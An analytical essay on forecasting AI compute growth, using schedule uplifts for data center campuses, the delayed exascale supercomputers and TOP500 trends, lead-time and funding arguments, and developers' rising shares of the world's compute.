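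*Optimism Bias*, guidance from the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, also tells planners to treat the different parts of a mixed program as separate projects. It allows a blended uplift, weighted by cost, only for standard and non-standard construction that can't be physically separated. Blending makes sense for a budget, where the costs of the parts add up, but less sense for a schedule when crews build the parts side by side, because finishing a hall on time doesn't speed up a late power plant.

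### One campus, two uplifts

Suppose a developer decides to build a 1 GW campus and promises to have it running in 24 months. HM Treasury's guidance gives average overruns in construction time for several types of project, based on a 2002 study of large UK public projects. The average is 4% for standard buildings, such as offices and airport terminals, and 39% for non-standard buildings, which include "high technology facilities".

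A forecaster would add 4% to the schedule and expect the campus after 25 months if they class it as ordinary sheds, or add 39% and expect it after 33 months if they class it as a high-technology facility. If the developer's compute grows 4x a year and a delay to this campus delays the whole growth curve equally, the smaller uplift lowers projected compute by about 11% and the larger by about 66%. The guidance supports either classification, so the choice between them matters more here than any other input.

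Splitting the campus into parts gives a better estimate. In the table, the halls get the uplift for standard buildings because the developer is repeating a design. The gas plant and its pipeline get HM Treasury's 25% uplift for non-standard civil engineering, a category that includes innovative utility projects. The planned durations are invented for the example.

| Part | Planned (months) | Uplift | Corrected (months) |
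|---|---|---|---|
| Halls | 20 | 4% | 21 |
| Delivery of accelerators | 18 | 3 months | 21 |
| Gas plant and pipeline | 22 | 25% | 27.5 |
| Final connection and testing | 2 | None | 2 |
| Whole campus | 24 | | 29.5 |

The first three parts proceed in parallel, and testing can't finish until all of them are ready. The campus therefore opens at 29.5 months, two months after the slowest part is ready. The power supply accounts for all of the 5.5-month delay. Another three months on the halls wouldn't change the opening date, but saving three months on the pipeline would bring it forward by three months.

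Even 29.5 months is somewhat optimistic, because any of the parts could finish last. The halls would miss month 27.5 if they overran by more than 37.5%, as about a third of the buildings in the Oxford data did, judging by the median and the 80th percentile. If the gas plant has a 50% chance of being ready by that month and the delays are independent, the chance that both are ready is only about one in three. That chance would be closer to one in two if the same problems tended to delay both. The risk is probably lower for repeated data halls, because the Oxford class includes concert halls and museums, but the median opening date will still be later than 29.5 months.

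A part sets the opening date only for the capacity that needs it. If the grid can supply half the campus from the start, that half doesn't need the gas plant and could open at around month 23, when its halls and chips are ready and tested. The developer would then be missing 500 MW for six and a half months instead of the full gigawatt. A forecaster who applied one uplift to the whole site would underestimate the developer's compute during those months.

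## The exascale supercomputer delays as a test case

None of the project types above includes accelerators. The most comparable finished projects are the first exascale supercomputers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second, or one exaflop. The US Department of Energy planned to have one in 2018. Its first, Frontier, passed an exaflop in 2022, and another, Aurora, did so in 2024. Growth in the speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers also slowed, but that slowdown is separate from Aurora's delay, which involved a single machine. The slowdown affected hundreds of buyers and began years earlier.

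### A date taken from a trend line

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the fastest supercomputers by their scores on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Supercomputers reached a teraflop (10¹²) in 1997 and a petaflop (10¹⁵) in 2008, according to *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. At the same pace, supercomputers would have reached an exaflop (10¹⁸) in 2019.

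DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hoped to go faster. In 2007 it asked a panel led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge whether engineers could build an exaflop machine by 2015 that would draw 20 MW and fill 500 racks. The panel concluded in 2008 that they couldn't, mainly because of power, as Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, later explained. The limit of 20 MW allows very little energy per operation:

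20 × 10⁶ watts ÷ 10¹⁸ operations per second = 20 picojoules per operation

Arithmetic circuits would soon need only 5 to 10 picojoules per operation, but moving data to and from memory would bring the total to at least 1,000 in a conventional design. Bill Dally, now Nvidia's chief scientist, sketched a more energy-efficient machine with 742 simple cores on each chip. It would have filled 583 racks and drawn 67 MW, though a later study estimated closer to 500 MW.

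Planners then kept the power limit and moved the date. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from 2010, assumed a cost under $200 million, a power draw under 20 MW and delivery in 2018. A planning table by John Shalf of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives the date as "2018 +1/-0", which allows for delivery one year late but not early. By 2013 the Department of Energy was aiming for around 2020.

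Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500 list, gave talks that year on why nobody would reach an exaflop by 2020. Bashor (2014), in *Horst Simon*, records his $2,000 bet with Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing center in Germany, that no machine would score an exaflop on Linpack by November 2019. Simon won, as the fastest machine on the list at that date, Summit, scored 149 petaflops. In January 2013, Simon and Jack Dongarra, another of the list's editors, expected an exaflop machine to take at least eight more years, according to The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* (2013). JASON thought a machine would probably reach a peak speed of one exaflop within six to ten years. Both forecasts were consistent with Frontier's date.

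Simon's reasons have held up less well than his date. He argued that recent efficiency gains came from a one-time switch to accelerators and simpler cores, and that the best machines still needed 1 to 2 MW per petaflop. Frontier needs about 0.018 MW per petaflop, at least a 55-fold improvement. Kogge had warned that a practical exaflop machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

Funding also contributed to the delay. Simon complained that Congress had provided too little money, while JASON saw no significant harm to national security if the department missed its 2020 target. Some of the four-year slip was therefore probably a spending choice, which a forecaster shouldn't treat as a technical delay.

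### Three machines and two chip suppliers

In April 2015 the Department of Energy announced a $200 million contract with Intel for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Aurora was supposed to reach a peak of 180 petaflops in 2018, using a future Intel processor called Knights Hill. Intel canceled Knights Hill in 2017, and the department switched to a plan for an exaflop machine due in 2021.

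The new design also depended on chips that didn't exist yet, including a graphics processor called Ponte Vecchio. Intel had planned to make the processor's main parts with a new 7-nanometer process, but in July 2020 it disclosed that the process was yielding too few working chips and was about a year behind its internal target. Intel had TSMC make Ponte Vecchio's compute tiles instead. Workers finished installing Aurora's processors in June 2023. About half the machine scored 585 petaflops that November, and Aurora reached 1.012 exaflops in May 2024.

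Frontier and El Capitan used AMD processors, which TSMC manufactured. The speeds and power in the table come from Simon (2025), in *Exponential Technologies*.

| Machine | Main chip supplier | Planned delivery | First exaflop score | Speed in June 2025 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AMD | 2021 | May 2022 | 1.353 exaflops | 24.6 MW |
| Aurora | Intel | 2021 | May 2024 | 1.012 exaflops | 38.7 MW |
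| El Capitan | AMD | Early 2023 | November 2024 | 1.742 exaflops | 29.6 MW |

Supercomputers are delivered before they post a Linpack score, so the gaps between planned delivery dates and first scores overstate the delays. Frontier's cabinets arrived in 2021, but the full machine didn't run Linpack until May 2022. A Chinese machine, OceanLight, reportedly passed an exaflop in 2021, but its owners never submitted a score to the TOP500 list.

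Aurora reached an exaflop about two and a half years after its planned date of late 2021. The delay is six years if measured from the original 2018 date, but that plan was for a machine with less than a fifth of the speed, and the Department of Energy abandoned it. The two-and-a-half-year figure is still a poor estimate for exascale machines in general. Frontier, which differed mainly in its chip supplier, had the same government customer and planned year but reached an exaflop two years earlier than Aurora.

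Aurora also uses about 38 MW per exaflop, roughly twice as much as either Frontier or El Capitan. Those two both beat the 20 MW per exaflop that DARPA's panel had hoped for, though years after 2015.

### When the TOP500 slowed

The speed of the 500th-ranked machine on the TOP500 list began to fall behind its trend in June 2008, seven years before the first Aurora contract. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, separated the slowdown into changes in the number of processors per machine and changes in the speed of each processor. Their processor figures cover new systems without accelerators or other special processors.

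| Yearly growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of number 500 | 1.91x until 2008 | 1.55x from 2008 to 2015 |
| Processors per new system | 1.29x until 2008 | 1.07x from 2008 |
| Speed per processor | 1.45x | 1.45x |
| Speed of number 1 | 1.94x from 1993 to 2013 | 1.37x from 2013 to 2026 |

The last row is calculated from the record scores in June 1993, June 2013 and November 2026. China's LineShine holds the latest record, 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Growth in the total for all 500 machines also slowed in 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds the same slowdown and reports that later growth matched Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years.

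Speed rises about 1,000-fold in 11 years at 1.91x a year, but only about 100-fold at 1.55x. By the earlier formula for slower growth, number 500 fell almost four months further behind its old trend each year. After 11 years at that rate, it would be three and a half years behind, longer than Aurora's delay. Aurora hardly affected the list's growth. In late 2024 it contributed 1.0 of the list's 11.7 exaflops, equal to three or four months of growth.

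The usual explanation for the slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so chip makers could raise clock speeds without using more power. Around 2005 transistors became so small that they leaked too much current, and clock speeds stopped rising. In The Next Platform (2019), Erich Strohmaier argued that commercial buyers, who own many of the list's smaller machines, immediately bought less or postponed purchases. Government laboratories had stable budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a bigger machine, which delayed the slowdown at the top of the list until about 2013.

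This explanation doesn't fit the 2015 data perfectly. Linpack speed per processor kept growing 1.45x a year because chip makers added cores, and the slowdown came from buyers adding fewer processors. Linpack uses extra cores well, but much commercial software doesn't, so buyers may have gained less from each new chip than the scores indicate. Growth stayed low long after the end of the 2007 recession, which some people blamed for the slowdown. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* adds that some buyers may have held on to their budgets while waiting for exascale technology. An article TOP500 published on its own site found no definitive cause.

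The end of Dennard scaling affected every chip buyer, including AI developers. If it had been enough to hold growth to 1.4x or 1.5x a year, the growth of AI systems should have slowed too.

### AI systems over the same years

AI supercomputers grew much faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. For the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year.

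AI systems grew faster than the TOP500 did after 2008, mainly because they added processors faster. The number of processors grew 1.6x a year in AI systems and only 1.07x in supercomputers, while speed per processor grew at fairly similar rates, 1.6x and 1.45x. On a logarithmic scale, processor count accounts for about four fifths of the gap. This split is approximate because the two sets of figures cover different years and different precisions.

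Adding chips raises both cost and power use. The exascale planners had set limits of $200 million and 20 MW. Frontier's contract came to about $600 million, but its power use stayed near the limit. In AI, the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9x a year and their power use grew 2.0x. By March 2025, the largest, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW. Its successor, Colossus 2, has 946 MW of IT power, almost twice the 500 MW that had made an exaflop seem unachievable.

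Growth depends on the type of buyer, even when the chips and precision are similar. Among AI systems measured at 16 bits, those owned by companies grew 2.7x a year, while those owned by governments and universities grew 1.9x. Companies could expect to earn revenue from a larger system, while public laboratories had to work within their budgets. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public AI system, was 22% as fast as Colossus.

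Some of the contrast is misleading because AI speeds are for 16-bit numbers and Linpack speeds are for 64-bit numbers. Summit, which opened in 2018, already had a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 exaflops, four years before Frontier passed an exaflop at 64 bits. Linpack scores are also measured, while the AI figures are theoretical peaks, often based on company announcements. Simon compares this method with the supercomputer lists of 1985. The AI dataset also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

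The gap looks smaller when measured from Summit, which led both rankings at the start of 2019. By March 2025, the Linpack record had risen about 12-fold, or 1.5x a year, and the AI record 57-fold, or 1.9x a year. The AI growth rate of 2.5x a year describes the whole top ten, and Summit was unusually large for its date.

Pilz and colleagues compare their growth rate of 2.5x a year with 1.45x a year for the top TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. They took the 1.45x rate from Benhari and colleagues' *Green HPC* (2024), which gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years. That rate is too low for the whole period. The record rose 29-million-fold between June 1993 and June 2025, or 1.7x a year, whereas growth of 1.45x a year would have given only about 150,000-fold. The 1.45x rate is close to the growth since 2013, so it works as a comparison for recent AI systems, but it greatly understates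 supercomputing's earlier growth.

### What a forecaster can take from it

The TOP500's growth rate is a bad guide to AI compute because the list mostly leaves out the companies building it. Only 27 new machines joined the list in November 2026, the fewest ever, which its organizers attribute to hardware going into large AI clusters instead. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (Weng, 2026) reports that the list's total performance rose just 4.4% in six months. The performance of the 500th-ranked machine has grown only about 1.1x a year since late 2024, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5x a year.

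The slowdown is more useful as an example of what happens when buyers stop adding chips. If a spending limit kept AI developers from increasing the number of chips in their leading systems, compute growth would drop from 2.5x a year to the 1.6x that comes from better chips. Compute would then fall about six months further behind the old trend every year. A limit on power would be worse, because AI systems' speed per watt has improved only 1.34x a year. A forecaster who expects either limit should use slower growth instead of a one-time delay.

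Such a limit might not show up in the largest systems first. Government laboratories hid the supercomputer slowdown for about five years by saving for bigger machines. The largest AI companies could similarly hide a slowdown by borrowing or by concentrating their chips at one site, so it might appear earlier in orders from smaller cloud companies.

Aurora's two-and-a-half-year delay is a poor standard adjustment for a late AI chip. Supercomputer designers work with technologies that are four or five years away, as The Next Platform (2022) notes, and Argonne's contract tied the lab to one supplier's unproven chips. An AI developer waiting for a new Nvidia generation can usually install the current one in the meantime and loses only the difference in performance.

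Multiple projects give less protection against delay when they share a supplier. The Department of Energy had three exascale machines under way, and Intel's trouble delayed Aurora but not Frontier, which used another company's chips. AI has many more large projects, but most of them depend on Nvidia and TSMC, so a failure like Intel's at either company would delay many sites at once.

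## Judging whether delays grow with scale

Supercomputing growth slowed because buyers stopped adding processors, and delays contributed little. In a September 2025 essay, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that delays could slow the growth of AI compute. They predict that each step up in size will take longer to build than the last. If they are right, shifting a long-range projection later by a fixed number of months won't correct it.

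### The lead-time argument

Edelman and Ho first consider investors, whom they expect to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute at a time and then wait for the returns. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. The second phase of xAI's first Colossus cluster alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

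Their other premise is that bigger purchases depend on things that take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
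| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The estimates come from a few cases. Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. ASML's chip-making machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a fab then needs time to install them and reach good yields. TSMC's Arizona fab was expected to take about three years to build, and Edelman and Ho add time for permits and planning.

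Across the table, lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Investors who wait for returns therefore wait longer at each step, and growth slows. This reasoning underlies their estimate that OpenAI's compute would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030. Their "trillion-dollar cluster" includes all the compute the company uses. A single installation of that size, as in Situational Awareness, would be much harder to build.

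The slope is best supported in the middle of the table. From buying chips to building a very large data center, typical investment rises 100-fold and the lead time rises by two years. Above $30 billion, the slope depends entirely on the table's entry for a new fab, and most of OpenAI's path to $1 trillion is in that range. The table also lists nothing slower than a fab. A developer going from $300 billion to $1 trillion would need more fabs, but chip makers could build them at the same time, so the lead time might stop growing.

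### Where the five years come from

As calculated earlier, an extra year per tenfold increase delays the trillion-dollar mark by only 1.8 years, or about two and a half if each tenfold step starts only after the previous one is finished. Edelman and Ho say the delays "accumulate" but give no formula. One way to get a five-year delay is to assume that OpenAI grows in yearly steps of 2.2x, its growth rate in the essay, and starts each step only after finishing the last.

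A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each step takes about four months longer than the one before. The first takes 16 months instead of 12, the second 20, and the fifth almost 33. Five steps bring OpenAI's compute from $15 billion to about $770 billion, with a total delay of

4.1 months × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 62 months

That is just over five years. Edelman and Ho don't reconcile their best guess of a year per tenfold increase with the essay's smaller figures of 8 and 4 months, and the choice matters about as much as the meaning of "accumulate":

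| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if steps overlap | Delay if each yearly step waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 5.1 years |

The five-year result also depends on how often investors stop to check. With half-yearly steps, the same rule and the same assumptions about fabs and power plants give a delay of more than nine years, because the developer goes through the longer lead time ten times instead of five.

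OpenAI's growth doesn't fit the waiting rule either. The 2.2x is the rise in its yearly compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that scale, the table gives lead times of two years or more. A company that finished each project before starting the next would have needed steps of about 4.8x every two years to grow that fast. OpenAI was starting new projects while earlier ones were unfinished, so 1.8 years is a better reading of the essay's inputs than five.

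### Lead times that the trend already includes

Even 1.8 years may be too much, because lead times have been growing for years as developers went from renting chips (the top row of the table) to building gigawatt campuses (the fourth row). The training compute of frontier models still grew four- to fivefold a year over much of that time.

Lead times that lengthen by a fixed amount per tenfold increase in compute only lower the growth rate, so a trend fitted to past growth already includes them. OpenAI's growth of 2.2x a year could be an underlying 3.3x a year slowed by lead times that grew by a year per tenfold increase. In that case, adding another year of delay per tenfold increase to the projection would count the same delay twice.

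The correction should cover only delays beyond those already reflected in the past trend. In the table, lead times rise by about 1.6 years per tenfold increase in scale between a very large data center and a new fab. If that slope replaced the past slope of one year per tenfold increase, OpenAI's growth would fall from 2.2x to 1.9x a year, and OpenAI would reach $1 trillion about 13 months later.

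Edelman and Ho could reply that investors used to make up for longer lead times by raising their spending faster, which was easy when a cluster cost $100 million but may not be possible at $100 billion. That is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it is more about funding than construction delays.

### Building in parallel

Edelman and Ho list several objections to their own argument. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and they build large sites in phases. Investors might not have to wait for a product if better benchmarks let them predict its revenue. Colossus 1 went up unusually fast, and a government-backed crash program could shorten other projects too. Edelman and Ho still doubt that any of this will prevent a slowdown.

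Anthropic's recent borrowing is strong evidence against the idea that investors wait. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of US data centers in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026. About $15.2 billion of the debt is for data centers at five sites with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power. Lenders provided that money before construction began, and different developers are building the sites at the same time.

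The remaining $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips. Lenders release it in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of more equipment, not on what the previous chips have earned. Lenders can also watch Anthropic's existing business, whose annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, long before most of the new capacity was due.

Building sites in parallel lets a company increase its total compute without making any one site larger. The Stargate sites in Milam and Shackelford counties, for example, are going up at the same time, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the larger one to take longer.

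Single sites seem to take longer to build as they grow. xAI took 9 to 12 months longer to reach 1 GW at Colossus 2 than to build the first phase of Colossus 1, which had a tenth of the power. That is close to Edelman and Ho's best guess, though part of the difference arose because xAI reused a factory for Colossus 1. Edelman and Ho also gave Meta's Hyperion as an example of a four- to five-year lead time, with an opening in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in 2028.

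Fabs are harder to replicate quickly, and their lead times affect every developer at once. But the table compares the cost of a fab-sized expansion with one developer's investment, while the need for new fabs depends on the whole industry's demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, well past the $300 billion in the table's last row. If new fabs were needed at $300 billion of industry spending, the shortage should already have arrived. In 2025, though, AI chip production was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than by the supply of logic chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AI developers were still taking over wafer capacity that had served other customers. That capacity can be taken over only once, so fabs may become the limit later in the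 decade.

### Growth in 2026

The essay's clearest prediction is that growth in developers' spending on compute will slow, but so far that growth has sped up. Growth of 2.2x from $13 billion would have put OpenAI at about $29 billion in mid-2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion that year. In November, Epoch AI put growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Edelman and Ho could still be right, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 results from decisions made in 2024 or 2025. The longer lead times of the next generation of sites would show up only later.

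Growth in world chip supply hasn't clearly slowed either. The computing power of chips sold is growing 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023, but Epoch AI attributes that earlier surge to the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100. At 2.5x a year, quarterly sales rise tenfold in two and a half years, so the industry has been through most of a tenfold increase without a statistically significant slowdown. If, starting in 2024, lead times had lengthened by a year for each tenfold increase, growth would have fallen to about 1.9x a year.

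The slowing growth of the total stock of chips is less worrying than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, and a later figure for growth over one year is 2.6x. Most of that decline comes from the small base the stock started from. After sales surge, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, and then its growth rate settles toward that of sales. Starting from almost nothing, sales that rise a steady 2.5x a year would multiply the stock by 3.5 in the second year, 2.8 in the third and 2.6 in the fourth. A forecaster who fits a line to the stock could mistake this slowdown for a delay.

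The largest single sites give the best sign of slowing. Their IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI puts the largest, New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW in November 2026. If that trend continued, the largest site would reach about 3.7 GW by mid-May 2028. The largest Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW, which would be seven months behind the trend. A faster builder could still close the gap, since sites like Colossus 2 can take well under 18 months to build. Companies may also prefer several 1 GW sites to one much larger one.

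A forecaster extending a recent trend in chip supply therefore has little reason to add growing delays before 2028. After that, the most likely cause of growing delays is a fab shortage. Someone scheduling a single site far larger than any before it should allow for the extra 9 to 12 months per tenfold increase in size, unless the build-time estimate is already based on sites of that size.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

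Growth in computing power can also slow even if every site opens on time, when companies stop paying for larger ones. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned at Abilene for 2026. The Abilene cluster has about 160 times the computing power, or growth of 3.55x a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, while Nesov put Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year.

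At that rate, the leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible and the second impossible unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and repeating that growth at 1.4x a year would take another 22 years, until 2050.

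This is a much sharper slowdown than the one Edelman and Ho predict. Their growth rates are in dollars, and compute grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper. An extra year of lead time per tenfold increase would slow OpenAI's spending growth from 2.2x to 1.8x a year, but its compute would still grow about 2.5x a year.

Commenters on Nesov's post thought 1.4x a year was somewhat low. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a weaker market, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would cut less than three years from the 22. Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3x a year and chips improving 1.2x a year. Together these give 1.56x a year, and at that rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

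The largest sites planned for 2028 would cost less than Nesov's $140 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $80 billion. Microsoft could link it with other campuses for one training run, but Nesov's spending trend probably won't hold until 2028 at any single site.

### Capital spending and cash flow

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so their budgets largely determine how fast it can grow. From 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened in the second quarter. If the trends Epoch AI used continue, Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash flow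 in early 2027, and Microsoft's would in the third quarter of 2028.

All five companies are profitable, so crossing the line doesn't force them to stop, but they need savings, loans or new shares to grow further. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also reports large leasing deals. Spending plans kept growing even as cash ran short. Between January and July, analysts' consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

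If outside funding stopped and the five companies could spend only what their operations bring in, spending growth would fall from 70% a year to about 23%. The table combines several rates of spending growth with a 1.4x annual improvement in chips' computing power per dollar.

| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in new capacity | Time lost each year against 2.5x growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4x | Less than a month |
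| 23% | 1.7x | 5 months |
| None | 1.4x | 8 months |

The first row is close to the 2.5x that Epoch AI measured, so spending and cheaper chips account for nearly all recent growth. In the second row, growth would slow considerably even if every building were finished on time.

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. The loan terms mostly support this. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest. The largest protected part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. At 8.5%, that part would cost Anthropic about $660 million more a year, less than 2% of what it now spends on compute. Higher interest rates alone therefore wouldn't stop such a deal, but it might fail if lenders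 refused to lend without a guarantee or suppliers refused to give one.

Market conditions have worsened since then. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money as Alphabet did. The chip sales figures end in mid-2026, so they can't yet show whether companies have cut orders.

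### Telling a delay from a shortage of money

Rental prices for chips help separate the two causes. Prices rise when buildings or chips are late, because developers with money compete for the capacity that exists, and fall when money is short, because developers give up capacity. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent capacity from xAI. The problem then was late or insufficient supply. If rental prices fell after the autumn sell-off and equipment orders were canceled, that would point to a shortage of money instead.

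Construction delays and funding shortages can cause each other. At Anthropic's five new sites, the cloud company Fluidstack starts paying rent only when a building is delivered, so a late building also delays the income that repays the loans. The debt for one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support, and Epoch AI thinks the risk of construction delays is part of the reason. However, a funding shortage also shortens lead times for transformers and turbines, because canceled orders reduce the queues.

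For this reason, a forecaster shouldn't apply both corrections in full. If longer lead times would limit growth in new capacity to 1.9x a year and funding would limit it to 1.7x, new capacity grows 1.7x a year. Applying both percentage reductions to the uncorrected 2.5x gives 1.3x, and after three years the projection would be less than half of what it should be.

The two corrections also start at different times. A funding shortage affects new orders immediately, but sites that are already funded keep opening. Anthropic's lenders, for example, expect to have paid out about $24 billion for TPUs by summer 2027. If funding stopped growing at the end of 2026, a forecaster should keep most of the capacity due in 2027 in the projection and start the slower growth in 2028.

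## Allowing for the ways developers work around delays

A developer whose new data center is six months late can sometimes start its next training run on time, because it has other chips and can rent more. The compute for a run is proportional to four quantities multiplied together:

world compute stock × developer's share of it × fraction used for the run × length of the run

Late fabs and buildings lower the first quantity. The developer can raise the other three to compensate, but neither share can pass 100%, and very long runs aren't worthwhile. Run lengths and the leading developers' share have been rising for years, so a trend fitted to past training runs already includes some workarounds and some delays. A forecaster should shorten a delay only for workarounds beyond those already in the trend.

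### A larger share of the world's chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mainly on how long chips take to install. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

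The table uses later estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column assumes 16 million H100e in operation.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
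| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

All five add up to 38%, or about half if only 12 million H100e were running. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, cloud customers and other uses.

You's example starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 20%. If their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, their share after t years is

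20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's compute instead grows 2.5x a year, close to the recent rate for chip sales, the share doubles in a year and a half and would reach 100% in under three and a half years.

A developer can make up for a fairly long delay by getting a larger share of the world's compute. If supply that grows 2.5x a year arrives six months late, the world has 37% less compute than planned. A developer that would have had 10% of the planned total then needs about 16% of the smaller total to have the same amount.

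Developers get that share mostly through contracts, since a few large cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI compute and have committed much of it to other customers for years. Anthropic has been the most aggressive buyer. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling to meet unexpected demand. But most of the $517 billion must be for capacity that doesn't exist yet, and construction delays hold up rented chips as much as owned ones.

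### Renting from a rival

Developers can work around construction delays by renting a competitor's data center that is already running. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80x in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had bought Anthropic's competitor xAI in February. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the deal would provide over 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month.

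Even so, the gain was small compared with Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 276,000 H100e. If Anthropic's compute had been growing 4x a year since December, it had about 2.1 million H100e in May. Colossus 1 added 13% to that, or about one month of growth at that rate.

The agreement, which includes part of Colossus 2, is also expensive, at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Fortune that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips.

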